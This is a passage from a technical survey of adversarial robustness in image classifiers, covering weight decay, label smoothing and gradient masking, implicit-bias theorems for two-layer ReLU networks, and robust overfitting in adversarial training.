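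With dropout, the full network used at test time roughly averages the predictions of the many thinned networks sampled during training. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that neither dropout nor averaging over several models gives much resistance to attack. Their evidence on dropout is indirect, because although attacks still fooled the maxout networks they trained with it, they did not compare networks with and without it.

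"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested whether averaging networks protects against attacks, using an ensemble of twelve maxout networks trained on MNIST. Each network had its own initial weights, dropout masks and order of training examples. An attack on the whole ensemble with ε = 0.25 produced an error rate of 91.1%. An attack designed to fool only one member still produced an error rate of 87.9% for the ensemble.

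Averaging reduces only what differs between the members. Suppose each member is linear, with weights equal to a common vector s plus its own random vector. Averaging twelve members shrinks the random part by a factor of about 3.5 (√12) but leaves s unchanged. An attack that follows the signs of s therefore lowers the average score by about ε‖s‖₁, however many members there are.

Goodfellow and colleagues suspect that real networks share such a component because they all learn something close to the linear classifier for the same data. To test this, they attacked a maxout network and gave the altered images to two other models. One was a linear softmax classifier, which extends logistic regression to more than two classes. The other was a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is far from linear because it recognises a class only near particular points. When the maxout network and the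 linear classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For the maxout and RBF networks, the figure was 54.3%. Linear behaviour seems to explain a good part of the shared mistakes, but not all.

Szegedy and colleagues found that attacks transferred between networks much less often. Images altered to fool their network with 200-unit layers fooled the one with 100-unit layers only 20.3% of the time. But they searched for the smallest change that fooled the first network, so the altered images probably lay just past its boundary, where a second network could easily still classify them correctly. An attack with ε = 0.25 moves images much further in the harmful direction.

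The same reasoning suggests why dropout does not remove the network's sensitivity to these directions. If many hidden units respond to the same direction in the input, the network still responds to it when half of them are dropped at random. As long as that direction helps to classify clean images, training does not push the network to stop responding to it.

### The case for stronger weight decay

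Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018) objected in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* that researchers had discarded regularisation after trying only modest amounts of it. They found the leading architectures very fragile under strong weight decay, which probably discouraged others from exploring it. They also showed that adversarial training can make a network less robust to changes outside its threat model. Adding the same constant to every pixel of a digit mostly changes the background shade and leaves the digit readable to people, but it harmed the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues more than an undefended one.

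Strong weight decay could plausibly help a small network. Tanay and Griffin note that in a network with one hidden layer, the score at an input is roughly the input's distance to the boundary times a local scale, and that weight decay keeps all the local scales small. As in the linear case, correctly classified examples then still influence training, which is why they describe high weight decay as a simple form of adversarial training.

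*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, by Galloway, Tanay and Taylor, makes the broadest claim, that weight decay is superior to adversarial training because it remains stable over a wider range of settings and reduces all kinds of generalisation error. Part of the support comes from the linear classifiers of 3s and 7s. With an ℓ1 penalty of λ = 32, the error under the attack with ε = 0.25 fell to 25%, slightly below the roughly 29% that adversarial training achieved. Galloway and colleagues present this result as a warning rather than a success, since a good score against one attack may be poor evidence of robustness in general.

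For deep networks they used CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. They compared a four-layer network of about 185,000 weights with the adversarially trained network that Mądry and colleagues had released, which has 32 layers and about 250 times as many weights. The results depended on the attack:

- **Random swaps of pixel values.** The small network was better once more than about 11% of the values had been swapped. At 26%, it classified 63.1% of the images correctly and the large network 31.7%.
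- **A gradient-based attack on a few values.** The attacker could change up to 1% of the values and aimed for a chosen wrong class. He succeeded 26.9% of the time against the small network and 28.4% against the large one.
- **ℓ∞ attacks.** The large network was better up to a budget of about 40/255, five times the budget of its training. Beyond that, the small network was better.

These results are weak evidence that weight decay can replace adversarial training, because the small network appears to have been trained with both. The training procedure that Galloway and colleagues describe includes label smoothing and, after the first 50 passes through the data, adversarial training with PGD. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of weight decay from that of a much smaller architecture.

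The advantage against large ℓ∞ attacks means little in practice. The small network's accuracy was already down to about 15% at a budget of 16/255, and guessing gets 10%. The attack also took only 20 steps of 2/255, so it could move each pixel at most 40/255 from its random starting point and could not make full use of larger budgets. The result for swapped pixels is more substantial, but random swaps test resistance to corruption, and an attacker who chose the swaps would reduce accuracy more.

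A cleaner comparison in the same paper is between the small network and a copy trained without weight decay. For ℓ∞ budgets below 16/255, weight decay usually added 3 to 6 percentage points of accuracy, and at most 6.8. This agrees with *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), where removing weight decay from adversarial training lowered accuracy by 5.06 points. Both findings support adding weight decay to adversarial training.

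Galloway continued to prefer weight decay in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019), arguing that it needs no choice of ε, does not multiply training time and is less specific to one attack. These are advantages for a designer who cannot predict the attack, but they do not show that weight decay alone gives a deep network useful protection against the worst change within a given budget.

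### Label smoothing and logit penalties

Some regularisers act on a network's outputs instead of its weights. A classifier with several classes computes one score per class, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities. Label smoothing changes the target probabilities used in training. With K classes and a smoothing factor α, the target for the correct class is 1 − α + α/K, and the target for every other class is α/K. For ten classes and α = 0.9, the targets are 0.19 and 0.09, and a network that meets them exactly gives the correct class a logit only about 0.75 above the others. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) introduced logit squeezing, which penalises large logits.

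Label smoothing and logit squeezing add little computation to training, and both seemed to improve robustness. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (Goibert, 2019) reported that label smoothing generally improved robustness to four common attacks on several image datasets. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues, 2019) proposed the two methods, combined with Gaussian noise, as a replacement for adversarial training. Networks trained this way kept about 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under iterative white-box attacks, compared with about 47% for an adversarially trained network.

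Their argument rests on a local version of the margin formula for linear classifiers. If the logits were linear around an input x, an ℓ∞ attacker would need a budget of

$$\varepsilon_L = \frac{z_y - z_j}{\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j\|_1}$$

to change the label from the correct class y to class j, where z stands for a logit. Adversarial training lowers both the numerator and the denominator, but the denominator falls much more. Shafahi and colleagues hoped to get the same effect by shrinking the logits directly. Label smoothing alone slightly reduced robustness, because the gap between the logits shrank as much as the gradients did. Gaussian noise alone helped a little. The combination made the gradients far smaller and produced a surge in measured robustness.

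The weakness of this argument is that the formula uses the gradient at a single point. A network that is flat at the training images but steep a short distance away gets a large ε_L without having a large margin. Shafahi and colleagues saw signs of this themselves. Low noise worked best against one-step attacks, but networks needed more noise to resist iterative attacks or attacks that began with a random jump out of the flattened region.

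Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues had already re-tested logit squeezing in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018). They trained the networks with Gaussian noise, as in the original proposal, and then varied the settings of the PGD attack. The table shows accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3.

| Training | 40 small steps, one start | 200 large steps, one start | 200 large steps, 10,000 starts |
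|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing with noise | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

On CIFAR-10 with ε = 16/255, logit squeezing looked better than adversarial training under the default attack, with 27.0% accuracy against 16.0%, but under the strongest attack it had 1.7% against 6.7%. When Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images, they found many local maxima in which an attack can get stuck, so an attack may need many starting points to find a change that works. An attack that estimates gradients from random samples also failed to reveal the problem, leaving the MNIST network with 54.1% accuracy. Logit squeezing is a clear case of gradient masking, because the penalty made adversarial examples harder to find but removed few of them.

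*Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) tested label smoothing without added noise. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with label smoothing (α = 0.9) had 94.74% accuracy on clean images and 74.83% under a 20-step PGD attack (ε = 8/255), compared with 51.24% under the same attack for an adversarially trained network. An attack that makes 20 attempts from varied starting points cut the label-smoothed network's accuracy to 0.15%, while the adversarially trained network kept 49.13%.

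The smoothed network also showed two of the symptoms that Athalye and colleagues list. One large gradient step reduced its accuracy to 67.17%, doing more damage than 20 smaller steps. Black-box attacks also did more damage than white-box ones. Images altered with PGD to fool an ordinary network, without access to the smoothed one, reduced the smoothed network's accuracy to 8.15% but left the adversarially trained network at 85.15%. Fu and colleagues still consider label smoothing worth trying where a quick, low level of defence is enough. That seems generous, since an attacker can defeat it by training an ordinary network and reusing the attacks that work there. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) demonstrates that label smoothing can also inflate measured robustness when combined with adversarial training.

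### Recent training recipes

Current training recipes combine many regularisers and run for much longer than those of 2014. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) evaluated 326 publicly available classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their robustness score combines accuracy under the fast gradient sign method and under PGD, each divided by accuracy on clean images. They also ran AutoAttack, a stronger set of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients.

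One comparison covers a family of training recipes from 2021 that combine data augmentation, a different loss and newer optimisers, without adversarial training. The A3 recipe makes 100 passes through the data, and A1 makes 600.

| Training | Score under gradient sign and PGD attacks | Score under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (19 models) | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| A3 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| A1 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
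| Adversarial training (11 other models) | 0.52 | 0.68 |

A1 comes close to adversarial training on the first score but is barely better than standard training on the second. The adversarially trained models do better under AutoAttack, which should be the harder test, so Hesse and colleagues probably ran it with a smaller perturbation budget. If so, the A1 models' accuracy collapsed under even smaller changes to the input.

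The AutoAttack scores fit gradient masking better than they fit Hesse and colleagues' suggestion that the recipes improve robustness by moving decision boundaries further from the data. Training for six times as long raised the score on weaker attacks from 0.32 to 0.47 but left the AutoAttack score at 0.05. Fine-tuning networks pretrained on unlabelled images shows a similar pattern, with a rise from 0.16 to 0.24 on the weaker attacks and none on AutoAttack. Hesse and colleagues chose the weaker attacks as their main measure partly because AutoAttack pushed nearly all models without adversarial training below 0.1 accuracy. Such low accuracy makes AutoAttack less useful for ranking these models, but it is strong evidence that modern regularisation has not made them robust.

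A smaller result is harder to dismiss as masking. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tests a regulariser that discourages a network from memorising its training images. An ImageNet vision transformer trained with the regulariser was more accurate under the fast gradient sign method, PGD and a stronger variant of PGD than the same network without it. Tanay and Griffin's account of linear classifiers would predict some gain of this kind, because in that account fitting noisy examples tilts the boundary towards the data.

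## The solutions that gradient descent prefers, and how robust they are

For a few simple models, researchers have proved which solutions the implicit regularisation of gradient descent favours and how well those solutions resist attack. In a linear classifier, this regularisation moves the boundary away from the training examples. In two-layer networks, it can lead to a fragile solution even though a robust one exists.

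### What happens after every training example is correct

The logistic loss keeps falling as the signed score m rises but never reaches zero, so once a classifier labels every training example correctly, gradient descent can always lower it further by enlarging the weights. The weights therefore grow without limit, but their direction converges, and in a linear classifier the direction determines the boundary.

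The examples with the lowest scores decide which direction the weights converge to. An example with a large score m pulls on the weights with a strength of about e^−m, so an example with a score of 5 pulls about 150 times as hard as one with a score of 10. When the weights have doubled, the scores are 10 and 20, and the first example pulls about 22,000 times as hard. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary matter, and training moves the boundary away from them. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that a linear classifier trained on separable data converges to the direction with the largest ℓ2 margin.

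Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved a related result for homogeneous networks. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by α multiplies its score by α^L for some fixed L. Two-layer ReLU networks are homogeneous with L = 2. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs plus a bias, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The second layer takes a weighted sum of these outputs.

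Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, restate the result for gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They assume a logistic or exponential loss and a network that at some point labels every training example correctly, with a low enough loss. From then on, the direction of the weights converges to a stationary point of this problem:

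$$\min_{\theta}\; \tfrac12\|\theta\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(\theta; x_i)\ge 1 \;\text{ for every training example } i$$

Here f is the network's score and θ contains all the weights and biases. The problem is to find the smallest weights that give every training example a signed score of at least 1. This is equivalent to maximising the parameter margin, which is the lowest signed score on the training set after scaling the weights to unit size. A stationary point satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which extend the zero-derivative condition to problems with constraints. It need not be the best solution, even among those nearby.

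### A large parameter margin with a small input margin

In a linear classifier without a constant term, the parameter margin equals the smallest ℓ2 input margin on the training set. In a network, the parameter margin depends on the size of the weights in all layers, and increasing it may not increase the smallest input margin.

Vardi and colleagues give an example, shown here for inputs of 100 pixels. Each of the 100 training examples has the value 10 in its own pixel and 0 everywhere else, so example i has its 10 in pixel i. The first 50 are labelled positive and the rest negative. Two networks each have one hidden unit per training example, which responds only to that example's pixel and has an output weight of +1 or −1 to match the label.

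| | Network with biases | Network without biases |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of each unit on its pixel | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Bias of each unit | −1 | 0 |
| Signed score on every training example | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of all squared weights and biases | 204 | 101 |
| ℓ2 change needed to flip a label | at least 5 | at most 2.83 |

The network without biases reaches the same scores with smaller weights, so its parameter margin is about twice as large. But it is easier to fool. On any training example, 99 of its units receive an input of exactly zero, and any increase switches them on. If an attacker adds 0.4 to each of the 50 pixels that belong to negative examples, each of the 50 negative units outputs 0.04, and together they lower the score of a positive example from 1 to −1. In the other network, the bias of −1 keeps those units off.

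The gap widens with the number of pixels. If there are 10,000 pixels and the examples have the value 100 instead of 10, the network with biases withstands any change up to size 50, while a change of size 2.83 still fools the network without them. The biases provide this robustness, but they add to the size of the weights without raising any score, so a preference for small weights discourages them.

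### Proofs that gradient flow reaches fragile networks

The example does not show which network training would find. Vardi and colleagues proved that, when the training inputs are nearly orthogonal, every stationary point of the margin problem is fragile. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the proof to clustered data and new test inputs. Both theorems concern ℓ2 attacks on two-layer ReLU networks of any width.

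| | Vardi and colleagues | Frei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | m training inputs of length √d, nearly at right angles | k Gaussian clusters whose centres have length √d and are nearly at right angles |
| Limit on their number | m ≤ (d + 1) / (3(p + 1)) | k(p + s + 1) ≤ (d − s + 1) / 10 |
| Labels | Each class has at least a fixed share of the inputs | Each class has at least a fixed share of the clusters |
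| Successful attack | Size of order √(d/m), fools every training example | Size of order √(d/k), fools almost every test input |
| Robust alternative | A network with m hidden units that withstands changes of nearly √d/4 | A network with k hidden units that withstands changes of √d/8 |

In the table, d is the number of pixels and p is the largest absolute inner product between two different inputs or centres. The term s equals 4σ√d ln d, where σ is the standard deviation of each pixel within a cluster.

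The proofs start from the KKT conditions, which make each hidden unit's weight vector a weighted sum of training inputs. Positive examples have plus signs and negative examples have minus signs in the sum for a positive unit (one with a positive output weight), and the signs are reversed for a negative unit. Let z be the sum of the positive training inputs minus the sum of the negative ones. Because the inputs are nearly at right angles to each other, moving in the direction z raises the input to every positive unit and lowers the input to every negative unit. Moving a positive example in the direction −z therefore increases no positive unit's output and pushes every negative unit towards switching on. The proofs then show that a short step is enough to change the score from 1 to −1.

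The direction z depends on the data, not on the example or network. The same change therefore causes every positive training example to be misclassified, and the opposite change does the same for every negative one. Both changes work on every network that gradient flow could reach. This is a proven case of attacks transferring between networks, which Goodfellow and colleagues observed in experiments.

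The theorem of Vardi and colleagues applies only to training examples, and only when there are fewer of them than pixels. In experiments with random inputs and labels, the same attack direction also worked on much larger training sets, of up to d^1.5 examples. It fooled the network on all the examples with the lowest scores, which made up at least 92% of each of these larger sets, with changes far smaller than √d. Widening the network from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. To get close to the limit, however, the researchers kept raising the learning rate until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, far lower than in normal training.

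Frei and colleagues removed the restriction to small training sets and showed that the network classifies new inputs from the clusters almost perfectly. The same preference leads to both the low standard error and the high boundary error. A linear classifier illustrates where the size √(d/k) comes from. Its weights are the sum of the positive centres minus the sum of the negative ones, divided by d. If the centres are exactly at right angles to each other, each has a signed score of 1. The weights have length √(k/d), so the boundary is √(d/k) away from each centre. With 100 clusters, that is a tenth of √d.

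When the classes have equal numbers of clusters, no linear classifier keeps all the centres further from its boundary than this one. It is also the nearest-centroid classifier, so the fragility cannot come from boundary tilting. The trained network is fragile because it stays sensitive to the directions of all k clusters at once, as a linear classifier must. Near each cluster, a robust network uses its non-linearity to respond only to that cluster's direction.

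The theorem's assumptions are hard to meet at realistic sizes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and at that size, with σ = 1, the condition in the table fails for any number of clusters. If the centres are exactly at right angles and the clusters are very tight (σ = 1/√d), it allows up to nine. The constants in such proofs are rarely the best possible, so the effect may well occur outside these limits. Frei and colleagues conjecture that it holds for many more clusters, including cases where the classes are no longer linearly separable. With only a few clusters, however, √(d/k) is not much smaller than √d, so the theorem is not evidence of fragility.

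### Feature averaging

The theorems on stationary points describe the limit of infinitely long training. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, instead analysed gradient descent run for a finite number of steps from small random weights. They proved that all hidden units with positive output weights end up with nearly the same weights, proportional to the sum of the positive cluster centres, and that units with negative output weights do the same with the negative centres. The resulting network classifies unaltered inputs almost perfectly, but its accuracy falls to almost zero under an attack of order √(d/k).

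This proof needs centres exactly at right angles, fixed output weights and a number of pixels that grows at least as fast as k¹⁰, which is ten billion for ten clusters. Li and colleagues still found the predicted averaging in simulations with ten clusters and only 3,072 pixels.

Li and colleagues also found a remedy that does not require adversarial examples during training, which is to label each example with its cluster rather than its class. Gradient descent then produces hidden units that each match one cluster centre. Adding up the predicted probabilities of the clusters in each class gives a two-class classifier that withstands changes of order √d, the best possible order. The finer labels do not guarantee this robustness by themselves. Li and colleagues constructed another network that fits the cluster labels almost perfectly and is still fragile, but gradient descent does not converge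 to it.

A similar effect appeared in deep networks. Li and colleagues trained an 18-layer network to separate the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the other five, and another to separate odd from even MNIST digits. In both tasks, training on all ten labels and then merging them into two groups gave higher accuracy under ℓ2 attacks than training on two labels. They attacked the networks only with standard PGD, so they may have overestimated the gain.

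### A different activation function

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, kept the two class labels and changed the hidden units instead. Their polynomial ReLU raises a unit's output to a power p and divides by the length of its weight vector to the power p − 1:

$$\frac{[\max(0,\, w\cdot x)]^p}{\|w\|_2^{\,p-1}}$$

For an input of length 1, this equals the ordinary ReLU output multiplied by cos^(p−1) of the angle between x and w. A unit therefore responds much less to inputs that point away from its weights, which makes each unit more likely to align with one cluster.

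For example, suppose there are 100 clusters, 50 in each class, whose centres have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The attacker takes an input at a positive centre and moves it by −0.01 along each positive centre and +0.01 along each negative one, a total ℓ2 change of 0.1. In a ReLU network that has averaged its features, the positive side falls from 1 to 0.5 and the negative side rises from 0 to 0.5, so the score drops to zero. In a polynomial network with p = 3 and one unit per centre, the positive side falls to 0.99³, or about 0.97. The 50 negative units each output 0.01³, which subtracts a total of 0.00005.

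Min and Vidal proved that, with K tight clusters, the averaging network fails at an attack size of about 1/√K. The polynomial network withstands attacks of up to about 0.71 (√2/2), however many clusters there are. This is half the distance between two centres, so no classifier could do better on every cluster.

A network that matches each unit to one cluster also needs a way to suppress weak responses. The 100-pixel network without biases also had one unit per example, but the small outputs of 50 units added up to a wrong answer. The power p prevents this in the polynomial network. Negative biases prevent it in the robust networks that Vardi, Frei and their colleagues constructed, and the step that converts scores to probabilities prevents it in the cluster classifier of Li and colleagues.

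The robustness theorem applies to networks that Min and Vidal wrote down by hand. In 2024 they conjectured that gradient flow from small initial weights leads to the averaging network with ReLU, and to the robust one when p is 3 or somewhat larger. If p is too large, almost all outputs and gradients vanish and training stalls. Li and colleagues proved the ReLU half of the conjecture in their own setting. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran report in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) that Min and Vidal proved in 2025 that gradient flow finds robust solutions with the polynomial activation on clustered data. Min and Vidal also measured large gains for shallow networks on real datasets, but the proofs rely on clusters at right angles to each other, and nobody has shown that photographs have that structure.

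### Leftovers from the initial weights

Real training stops after a finite time, so a network's final weights may still depend partly on their random initial values. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that an attacker can usually fool a randomly initialised convolutional network even before training, using an ℓ2 change of order ‖x‖₂/√d, about the size of a single typical pixel value.

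Training may not remove this fragility in directions orthogonal to the data. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied data that lie in a (d − ℓ)-dimensional linear subspace of a d-dimensional input space. Each gradient step changes a hidden unit's weights by a combination of training inputs, so the part of the weights in the other ℓ directions keeps its initial value, which an attacker can exploit. If ℓ is a fixed fraction of d and enough hidden units are active, an attack of about the same size as the network's score can flip the label. This attack is small compared with the input, whose length is of order √d, because the loss has almost no gradient once the scores are moderately high, so the scores stay small.

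Like the tilt that Tanay and colleagues built into their classifiers, this weakness does not show on natural images, but it comes from the initial weights and requires no noise in the data. Melamed and colleagues assume nothing about the number of examples or the length of training, but they do assume that only the first layer learns. Their proof also needs well over 32 unused directions for each hidden unit, so it does not cover wide networks. Real images only roughly fit the premise that some directions are unused. In MNIST, 153 of the 784 directions contain 95% of the variance, but the other directions still vary enough to provide some information during training.

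Here weight decay provably helps a non-linear network. With step size η and penalty strength λ, every step multiplies the leftover weights by 1 − ηλ, and fitting the data does not restore them. For η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, they shrink to a fortieth of their initial size after about 74,000 steps. Starting with smaller weights has the same effect. The theorem bounds the gradient in the unused directions, which is weaker than a bound on the input margin, and it gives no protection in the directions the data use. In experiments on MNIST images reduced to 32 directions, smaller initial weights in the first layer made the network harder to fool with unrestricted attacks, but had almost no effect on attacks confined to those 32 directions.

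### Slow progress towards a robust limit

Even when the limit is as robust as possible, gradient descent may take a very long time to reach it. Smorodinsky and colleagues studied perhaps the smallest non-linear case, with one input value, two training examples and two hidden units:

$$f(x) = \max(0,\, w_1x+b_1) - \max(0,\, w_2x+b_2)$$

The negative example is at −1 and the positive one at 1. The best boundary is at 0, which gives an input margin of 1, and gradient flow converges to it. For gradient descent with a fixed step size of at most 0.5, the researchers proved that the gap between the actual margin and the best one shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps. This holds for almost all initial weights that give a loss below 0.5.

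This is because the boundary lies at (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂). Once each unit responds only to its own example, each step changes a unit's weight and bias by equal amounts. The numerator then approaches a constant that depends on the initial weights and is almost never zero. The denominator keeps growing, but only as ln t, because the loss gradient shrinks as the scores rise. The paper's update rules give the following path for initial weights w₁ = 2.5 and w₂ = −0.5, zero initial biases and a step size of 0.05.

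| Steps | Position of the boundary | Input margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 500 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 1 million | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 1 trillion | 0.04 | 0.96 |

Training first reduces the margin and then increases it very slowly. Getting within 0.01 of the best margin would take about 10⁴⁴ steps. Smorodinsky and colleagues call this rate prohibitive, and it is prohibitive for reaching the optimum, but the practical loss in this example is modest because the margin never falls below about 0.83. The example is also unfavourable. Of 10,000 simulated runs, 2,368 learned to classify both points, and only about a tenth of those had a numerator this large. The researchers think it highly unlikely that larger networks converge faster, but they have not proved this.

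Other optimisers can speed up convergence in linear models. Normalised gradient descent adjusts its step size to the current loss, so the steps do not shrink as the loss falls, and the gap closes in proportion to 1/t. Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that such large steps could switch off ReLU units permanently, and that a faster method may converge to different solutions.

### Adversarial training has preferences too

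Putting the attacker into the training objective still leaves many solutions to choose from. If a linear classifier can withstand every allowed change to every training example, many others usually can as well, and the optimiser decides between them. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, analysed this choice for logistic regression under ℓ∞ attacks with budget ε. They proved that gradient descent converges to the direction that solves

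$$\max_{\|w\|_2=1}\;\min_i\;\big(y_i\, w\cdot x_i - \varepsilon\|w\|_1\big)$$

The term ε‖w‖₁ accounts for the attack, using the dual of the attack's norm. But the weights are scaled to unit ℓ2 norm because of gradient descent, regardless of the attack.

The theorem assumes that some linear classifier withstands all the allowed changes, and it holds for any constant step size. An earlier proof from 2020 needed step sizes of order e^−√d, or roughly 10⁻¹² for a 784-pixel image. The distance to the limiting direction shrinks in proportion to ln ln t / ln t, and Feng and Paudice give a two-example dataset on which it shrinks no faster. The loss can also behave worse than in ordinary training. For any budget and any number of steps, some dataset leaves the loss a fixed amount above its minimum after that many steps.

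The mismatch between the norms can make the margin much smaller than it could be. Suppose the training set contains one positive image and its exact negative, and the classifier has no constant term. The positive image has one pixel with value 1 and 400 pixels with value 0.2. Ordinary gradient descent gives each pixel a weight proportional to its value. Adversarial training with ε = 0.1 first subtracts 0.1 from each value, so the weight on the brightest pixel is nine times the weight on each of the others.

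Coordinate descent reaches a different solution from gradient descent because it changes only one weight at each step, the one with the largest derivative. Here that is always the weight on the brightest pixel, so all the other weights stay at zero.

| Training | ℓ∞ change needed to flip the label | ℓ2 change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, gradient descent | 0.21 | 4.1 |
| Adversarial (ε = 0.1), gradient descent | 0.22 | 4.1 |
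| Ordinary or adversarial, coordinate descent | 1 | 1 |

Both adversarially trained classifiers withstand the attack they were trained on. They differ in how much margin they leave for new images, which may have lower scores than the training images. In this example, changing the optimiser increases the ℓ∞ margin almost fivefold, while adversarial training with gradient descent barely increases it. Training with ε above 0.2 would also help, because gradient descent would then give no weight to the 400 dimmer pixels and find the same solution as coordinate descent.

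Gradient descent measures the size of a step in ℓ2 and coordinate descent measures it in ℓ1, so choosing between them resembles choosing between an ℓ2 and an ℓ1 penalty. The better choice again depends on the threat model. Against ℓ2 attacks, the classifier from coordinate descent has about a quarter of the margin of the other two classifiers. In 2024, Tsilivis and colleagues, among others, extended the analysis of adversarial training to other linear networks and training dynamics. No comparable theorem identifies the solution that adversarial training will reach in deep networks.

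## Overfitting in adversarial training and the attempts to regularise it

Adversarial training makes a network far more robust than regularised training on clean data does, but if it continues too long, robust overfitting undoes part of that gain. Rice and colleagues, who named the problem, tried the standard regularisers as remedies, and only adding extra data clearly beat stopping early. Later researchers got better results from the same regularisers by changing how strongly and when they were applied.

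### Robust error rises late in training

Rice and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ attacks with ε = 8/255. They made 200 passes through the data and divided the learning rate (the size of each step on the weights) by ten after pass 100 and again after pass 150. Shortly after the first reduction, robust error on the test set reached its lowest value, 43.2%. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even though robust error on the training set kept falling. They found the same pattern on three other image datasets.

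| Data | ε | Robust error, best and final | Standard error at the same points |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 8/255 | 39.0%, 45.6% | 10.2%, 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2%, 51.4% | 13.9%, 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 71.9%, 78.6% | 47.3%, 45.9% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7%, 85.5% | 37.0%, 50.5% |

On the first three datasets, standard error fell slightly while robust error rose, so the whole increase was in boundary error. On CIFAR-10, boundary error rose from 29.3% to 38.0%. Monitoring standard error alone would not reveal the problem. The ImageNet figures are rougher because they come from further training of a released network whose errors fluctuated widely. Under ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, the effect was smaller, with a rise from 28.4% to 31.1%.

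The timing suggests that cutting the learning rate triggers the overfitting, since smaller steps let the network fit the attacked training images more closely. Rice and colleagues therefore tried schedules that lower the learning rate gradually. The error curves became smoother, but the networks still overfitted, and their best robust error was higher than with the sudden cut.

Using a smaller network does not help either. Doubling the width of the CIFAR-10 network lowered the best robust error from 43.2% to 41.8% and the final robust error from 51.4% to 48.8%. Longer training and a larger network both let a model fit the training set more closely, but only longer training made it less robust.

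Early stopping accounts for much of the apparent progress since the first work on adversarial training. TRADES, a method from the paper that introduced boundary error, had a reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which researchers regarded as a large improvement. Rice and colleagues used the same architecture and attack and got 42.3% from plain adversarial training by keeping the best checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training. When they ran TRADES to the end of training, its robust error rose to 50.6%.

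Picking a checkpoint by its test error uses data that should stay unseen, but a small held-out set works almost as well. For an 18-layer residual network, the checkpoint picked by its error on 1,000 held-out training images had a robust error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the one picked by test error.

### Penalties that are too weak or too strong

Rice and colleagues used this 18-layer network to compare early stopping with other regularisers, choosing the best setting for each. The network is smaller than the wide one above, so its errors cannot be compared with the earlier figures.

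| Addition to adversarial training | Final robust error | Best robust error | Standard error at the best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 46.9% | 46.7% | 18.2% |
| ℓ1 penalty | 53.0% | 48.6% | 15.4% |
| ℓ2 penalty | 55.2% | 46.4% | 14.9% |
| Cutout | 48.8% | 46.7% | 16.4% |
| Mixup | 49.1% | 46.3% | 19.0% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 47.1% | 40.2% | 17.2% |

(The original table misprints the gap between the two ℓ2 errors, which is 8.8 points, and the text gives the best ℓ2 strength as 0.05 in one place and 0.005 in another.)

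At their best checkpoints, the networks trained with ℓ2, cutout or mixup were about as robust as the one trained with early stopping alone. The ℓ2 penalty lowered standard error by more than three points but robust error by only 0.3 points. The early-stopped network already had the usual amount of weight decay (λ = 0.0005), so these results do not mean that weight decay is useless in adversarial training.

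The researchers tested each regulariser at several strengths and found no good middle setting. Of four ℓ1 strengths, the two weakest left clear robust overfitting. The two strongest gave the same robust error on the test set as on the training set, but it was high on both. The ℓ2 penalty behaved the same way. Cutout with larger squares slowed the overfitting without ending it, and even the best size, 14 pixels, brought no gain when combined with early stopping. Mixup stopped robust error from rising, but the network fitted the data less well.

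Extra data was the exception. The network trained on CIFAR-10 and 500,000 additional images labelled by an ordinary classifier. Its robust error swung by almost 10 points from one pass to the next instead of climbing steadily, which explains the large gap between its final and best errors. Some of the advantage at the best checkpoint may be luck, since picking the lowest of many fluctuating errors makes the method look better than it is. Still, the six-point gain is large and fits the argument of Schmidt and colleagues (2018) that robust classification needs more data than standard classification.

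### Augmentation with averaged weights

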